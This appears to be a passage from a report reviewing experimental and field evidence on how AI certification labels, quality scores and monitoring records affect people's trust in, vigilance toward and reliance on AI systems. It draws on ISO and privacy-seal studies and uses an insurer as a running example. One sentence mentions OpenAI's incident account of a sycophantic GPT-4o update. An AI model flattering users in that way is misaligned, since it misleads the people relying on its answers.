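After the interviews, Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan decision) and one low-stakes scenario (music, route planning or price comparison), then rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. After reading about the Digital Trust Label, they rated the same two systems again, this time as certified ones.

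Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones, so certified high-stakes systems were trusted less than uncertified low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points in the high-stakes scenarios and 4.6 in the low-stakes ones. The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without hearing about the label. Participants could easily guess the purpose of the second round of questions, and some may have raised their ratings to be consistent or helpful. The label's owner contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample but, according to the paper, had no part in the research.

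De Almeida and colleagues avoided the before-and-after problem by showing different versions to different people. In their first experiment, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. Half saw a certification label with an explanation of what it meant. All 128 rated MyJob on seven-point scales. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed the seven European criteria. The third had 846 participants, nearly all living in the UK, and included high-stakes uses (job and university applications) and low-stakes ones (music and television recommendations).

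The table shows the change in trust in each experiment. For de Almeida and colleagues, this is the change in cognitive trust. The last column divides each change by the approximate spread of people's ratings to make the two scales comparable.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Change in trust | In standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | Same people, before and after the label | +9.1 on a 0–100 scale | 0.3 |
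| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | Same people, before and after the label | +6.6 on a 0–100 scale | 0.3 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Simple label or none | +0.95 on a 1–7 scale | 0.7 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Simple label or none | +2.06 on a 1–7 scale | 1.5 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Detailed label or none | +2.63 on a 1–7 scale | 1.6 |
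| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 | Detailed label or a statement that there is none | +0.79 on a 1–7 scale | 0.7 |

Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes of up to 0.51 because they divide by the spread of the changes, which is smaller than the spread of the ratings. Dividing by either is legitimate, but only dividing by the spread of the ratings allows a comparison with experiments on separate groups.

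The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies fivefold. The first two experiments by de Almeida and colleagues used the same scenario, simple label and kind of recruitment, yet the effect more than doubled from the first to the second. The two 95% intervals, 0.52 to 1.38 points and 1.75 to 2.36, do not overlap, so something besides the label must have differed between the samples. The third experiment's estimate is the most useful because its sample was the largest and the most like the general public.

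The two teams disagree about whether the label has a larger effect when stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains in high-stakes scenarios, though the table shows that the difference in trust gains almost disappears after allowing for the wider spread of ratings in those scenarios. De Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned people to high or low stakes and found no reliable difference in the label's effect.

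The experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* can't fully support its subtitle, "AI Certification Labels Increase Adoption through Trust". Participants rated statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future", but none of them actually adopted a system, and the employer, not the applicant, decides whether to use MyJob. The "through trust" part comes from a statistical model in which the label raises trust and trust raises intention. Participants answered the questions about trust and intention in one sitting, so a general liking for the certified system could have raised both ratings.

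Wischnewski and colleagues got a different result in 2024. In their preregistered online experiment, seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but they did increase it among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Seals may pass on trust that people already have in the issuer. But researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, and those who do may differ in other ways, such as paying more attention to official marks.

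If that reading is right, the issuer matters as much as the design. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, 49% wanted a government to award such labels, 37% preferred a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% chose a company. The explanation in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment described a specialist foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from a European Commission group, and it may have worked partly because most people would respect such an issuer. An insurer that publishes its own monitoring report has no outside issuer whose reputation could lead people to trust it.

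### What happens to systems without a label

De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment also tested whether a label on one system harms another that has none. Everyone rated two systems in turn. Half the participants saw a label on the first system only, and the rest saw no labels. Their intentions to use each system, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| | First system | Second system (never labelled) |
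| --- | --- | --- |
| First system had a label | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| Neither system had a label | 3.40 | 3.32 |

People who had seen a label preferred the labelled system to the unlabelled one by 1.01 points. The label raised the labelled system's score by 0.64 points and lowered the unlabelled system's by 0.29. The remaining 0.08 was a difference that existed without any label. Almost 30% of the labelled system's advantage therefore came from the drop in the unlabelled system's score. Cognitive trust in the unlabelled system also fell, by 0.30 points, but the fall in affective trust was too small to distinguish from chance.

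The wording probably sharpened the contrast. Participants read that each unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", which companies seldom announce about their own products. A customer who sees no label may not think about certification at all. Both groups read this statement about the second system, though, so it can't explain the whole difference between the groups.

A fall in trust in unlabelled systems can be reasonable, because the absence of an informative certificate is evidence that a system is unreliable. Suppose half of all systems are reliable, every provider applies for a certificate, and the certifier passes 90% of the reliable systems and 30% of the unreliable ones. Out of 100 systems, 60 get a certificate, and 45 of those are reliable, or 75%. Of the 40 without one, five are reliable, or 12.5%.

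But if only one provider in ten applies, six systems hold a certificate and 94 do not. Of those 94, 48% are reliable, almost the same share as before. AI certificates are still mostly voluntary, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a system is unreliable. Participants in the experiment could not know how common the label was.

In Pfeuffer's traffic-light study, 100 German speakers living in Germany or Austria rated products with and without labels in mixed order. When they had no label to go on, they rated products about as highly as those with a yellow label. Green labels raised trust, acceptance and intention to use above that level, and red labels lowered them. The Bayes factor for the effect on trust, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was about 10²³². This is overwhelming evidence that the colours affected these participants' trust, but it does not measure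 the size of the effect.

If people behave this way in shops, a company whose product would get a red mark gains by showing no mark, because customers will treat the product as average. Most marks in a voluntary system would then be green. Pfeuffer argues for compulsory graded labels, which would remove this advantage, although auditors would first need a defensible way of assigning the colours. The same incentive applies to monitoring records. An insurer that publishes a 2% error rate may look worse than a competitor with a 4% rate that publishes nothing.

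Two further results suggest limits to the labels' effect. The colours changed people's ratings of a product but not of its brand, although participants saw each pairing only once. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI also reacted more strongly to both green and red, so labels may help least the people who know little about AI. Pfeuffer warns that some of this difference could have arisen because ratings were already near the bottom of the scale.

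### Before and after using the system

All these ratings were of hypothetical systems that the raters had never used. In a 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and others, 644 people worked online with an AI system that identified bacterial infestation. Some were told the system was certified, and some used a reliable version while others used an unreliable one. The following results come from *Certified But Imperfect*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the research.

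| | Certified | Not certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust before use | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| Vigilance before use | 3.67 | 3.87 |

OwnYourAI describes the first difference as a 10.65% increase in trust. A percentage of a rating means little, because the lowest point on such a scale is arbitrary. The difference of 0.34 points is clearer, but comparing its size with the effects in the other experiments would require knowing the spread of the ratings.

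The drop in vigilance is helpful if the system is good and people would otherwise waste time checking it, but harmful if the system is worse than its certificate suggests. At the insurer, for example, a less vigilant customer would be less likely to notice that an answer cites last year's wording. The certificate lowered vigilance before anyone had seen the system work, so it did so for good and bad systems alike.

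After people had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance. Certification no longer affected either directly, but it indirectly reduced trust when the system performed badly, because people expected more of a certified system and the same errors fell further short of their expectations. A company that certifies a mediocre product may therefore gain trust at the sale and lose more of it later.

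The result for reliance was more favourable. Among people using the unreliable system, those who believed it was certified followed its correct advice more often. But calibrated reliance also requires people to reject wrong advice. Suppose the system gives 60 correct and 40 wrong recommendations. Someone who follows 70% of each kind accepts 42 correct ones and 28 wrong ones. If a certificate raises both shares to 80%, the person accepts 48 and 32, but is no better at telling good advice from bad. OwnYourAI does not report how often participants followed wrong advice.

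In the experiment, certification had no direct effect on how much people said they trusted the system after using it, but it still affected what they did with the system's advice. Measuring trust alone is therefore not enough.

How much experience corrects a first impression depends on whether people find out about errors. Someone who uses a programming assistant learns within minutes whether the code runs. The insurer's customers may ask one question a year and discover a wrong answer only when they make a claim. They can remain in the "before use" state for years, and a misleading certificate could influence them the whole time.

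### Choices with money at stake

The best evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), who tested quality scores and did not ask participants about trust. For *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, they recruited 330 people online. Each person made 30 decisions about whether a skin image looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, and each correct answer earned about ten pence.

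Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others, with partial disclosure, also saw each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had high test scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose training data were too poor for them to work well in practice. Real systems that pass their tests rarely fail this badly in use.

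Suppose six of the ten systems are bad. Two of the six have high scores, as do the four good ones, so someone who picks a high-scoring system has a 4/6 chance of getting a good one. The chance of a correct answer is then

(4/6 × 90%) + (2/6 × 15%) = 65%

compared with 45% for a random choice and the roughly 55% that the researchers expected from people working alone. The score therefore turns delegating from a bad bet into a good one. The table gives the same calculation for all three groups, along with what participants did.

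| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer, random choice | Chance with a high-scoring system | Decisions delegated, with or without scores | Extra correct answers in ten, thanks to scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The scores changed which systems people chose, and this made people more accurate except where nearly every system was bad. Because the scores did not reliably change how often people delegated, a study that measured only adoption would have found no reliable effect of disclosure.

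In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people without scores delegated too little to AI when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. They learned after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad barely improved. The 644 people in the bacterial experiment did adjust to what they experienced, probably because they worked with one system, while Erlei and colleagues replaced the pool of systems each time. A customer of a service whose model keeps changing may be closer to the situation with changing pools, where up-to-date monitoring figures could help most.

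A further group of 30 people got full disclosure, covering both test accuracy and data quality. Nine of their ten systems were bad, but they could identify the good one with certainty. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions. Delegating all 30 decisions would have earned an expected 810 coins, and they earned 147 fewer on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but their experiment can't separate them. Accurate and complete information did not produce fully calibrated reliance. The group was small, and the researchers did not test full disclosure with fewer bad systems.

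These scores were also unusually easy to use, since few customers will ever see ten insurers' error rates side by side. They appeared beside each system in the same format when participants were choosing, and they accurately measured what participants had been told they measured.

### Monitoring records and incident reports

Interviews provide evidence more closely related to monitoring. In a 2026 study summarised by OwnYourAI, 15 experts and 15 ordinary users discussed how AI certification should work. The experts wanted a new check at every update, while the ordinary users thought a yearly check would be enough. Both groups wanted frequent verification and testing in real conditions for high-risk systems. However, people may want frequent checks without ever reading the results or changing their behaviour because of them.

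Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that displaying hygiene grades improved restaurants' kitchen practices and led customers to choose better-graded restaurants. A hygiene grade is closer to a monitoring record than to a one-time certificate, because inspectors return and the grade can fall. Unlike the insurer's report, though, it would come from an outside inspector, use a common scale and be posted on the door. In health care, publishing results for hospitals and doctors also changed patients' choices, but it gave providers a reason to avoid the sickest patients. An insurer that published its assistant's error rate could similarly improve the figure by sending every difficult question to the telephone line.

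After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010). Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Fewer claims could mean that patients trusted the hospital more or that they had already been paid. Still, the study weakens the fear that admitting errors must lead to more claims.

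Evidence of how people react to AI companies' own incident reports is mostly anecdotal. Willison preferred OpenAI's second, franker account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which shows that candour can impress an expert reader. His reaction is little evidence about the hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users who never read either account.

The insurer could run a direct test by randomly assigning each customer to see nothing, a certification label, last month's error rate, or a year's history that includes the July fault and its repair. It would then record how often customers checked an answer, by opening the policy wording or calling staff, and whether that answer was right.

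Suppose 10% of customers now check. By the sample-size formula used earlier for error rates, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,800 answers in each group, which is enough to test whether the record changes behaviour. Testing calibration takes far more, because the insurer has to know whether customers check the wrong answers more often. At a 2% error rate, 3,800 wrong answers come from about 190,000 conversations, so the four groups need 760,000, or about three weeks of traffic. The insurer would also have to find the wrong answers among them. Only a large deployer could run such a test in a reasonable time, but the test would cost it little compared with years of publishing reports that may not work.

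### Certified suppliers and their customers

Business customers are more likely than individuals to read a record, because they pay someone to do it. They also have more at stake and can ask for evidence. The best field studies of how certificates affect suppliers cover factories certified under the ISO 9000 quality-management standards, which predate ISO/IEC 42001 and follow a similar approach.

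In 2006 Ann Terlaak and Andrew King published an analysis of US manufacturing sites over 11 years. Sites grew faster after certification, and operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger in industries where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers, as would be expected if buyers use certificates in place of information they can't easily get. A company buying access to a closed AI model has similar difficulty learning about its supplier.

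David Levine and Michael Toffel followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies in a study published in 2010. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and the surviving adopters had faster growth in sales and employment. Comparing similar companies accounts for some differences between them, but not for those missing from the data, such as an ambitious new manager who both seeks a certificate and finds new customers. Following the same site over time, as Terlaak and King did, has a related weakness, because a factory may apply for certification just when it is preparing to expand.

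Certified suppliers can have fewer faults simply because of which suppliers choose to apply. Suppose 50 AI suppliers are well run and have two serious faults a year each, and another 50 are badly run and have six. Forty of the first group get certified, but only ten of the second. Certified suppliers then average (40 × 2 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 2.8 faults a year and the others 5.2, even if the certificate itself prevents none. Choosing a certified supplier still reduces the number of faults a buyer can expect, but a badly run supplier that buys a certificate and changes nothing else will continue to have six a year.

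Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. Benjamin Edelman checked websites holding a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, against data on which sites were safe. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little checking, so the seal was most attractive to sites that had trouble being believed. Customers who trusted a site more because of the seal were, on average, mistaken. A buyer therefore needs to know how many applicants an issuer rejects and whether it ever withdraws a certificate.

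None of these studies measured trust. Sales may rise after certification because buyers trust the supplier more, or because their purchasing rules exclude suppliers without the certificate. Many companies require a SOC 2 report, for example. They rule out providers without one before an engineer compares models, and a report meets the requirement even if nobody reads past the accountant's opinion. Having the report lets a provider bid and helps a purchasing manager defend the choice later, but the people who use the model may not trust it more as a result.

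The insurer's behavior after signing shows more about its trust than the contract does. If the provider's record had earned that trust, the insurer might test updates less often, accept weaker audit rights or let the model handle claims as well as questions. If it still grades 1,000 conversations a day and keeps a second provider ready, it signed because of the record but doesn't trust the provider enough to check less.
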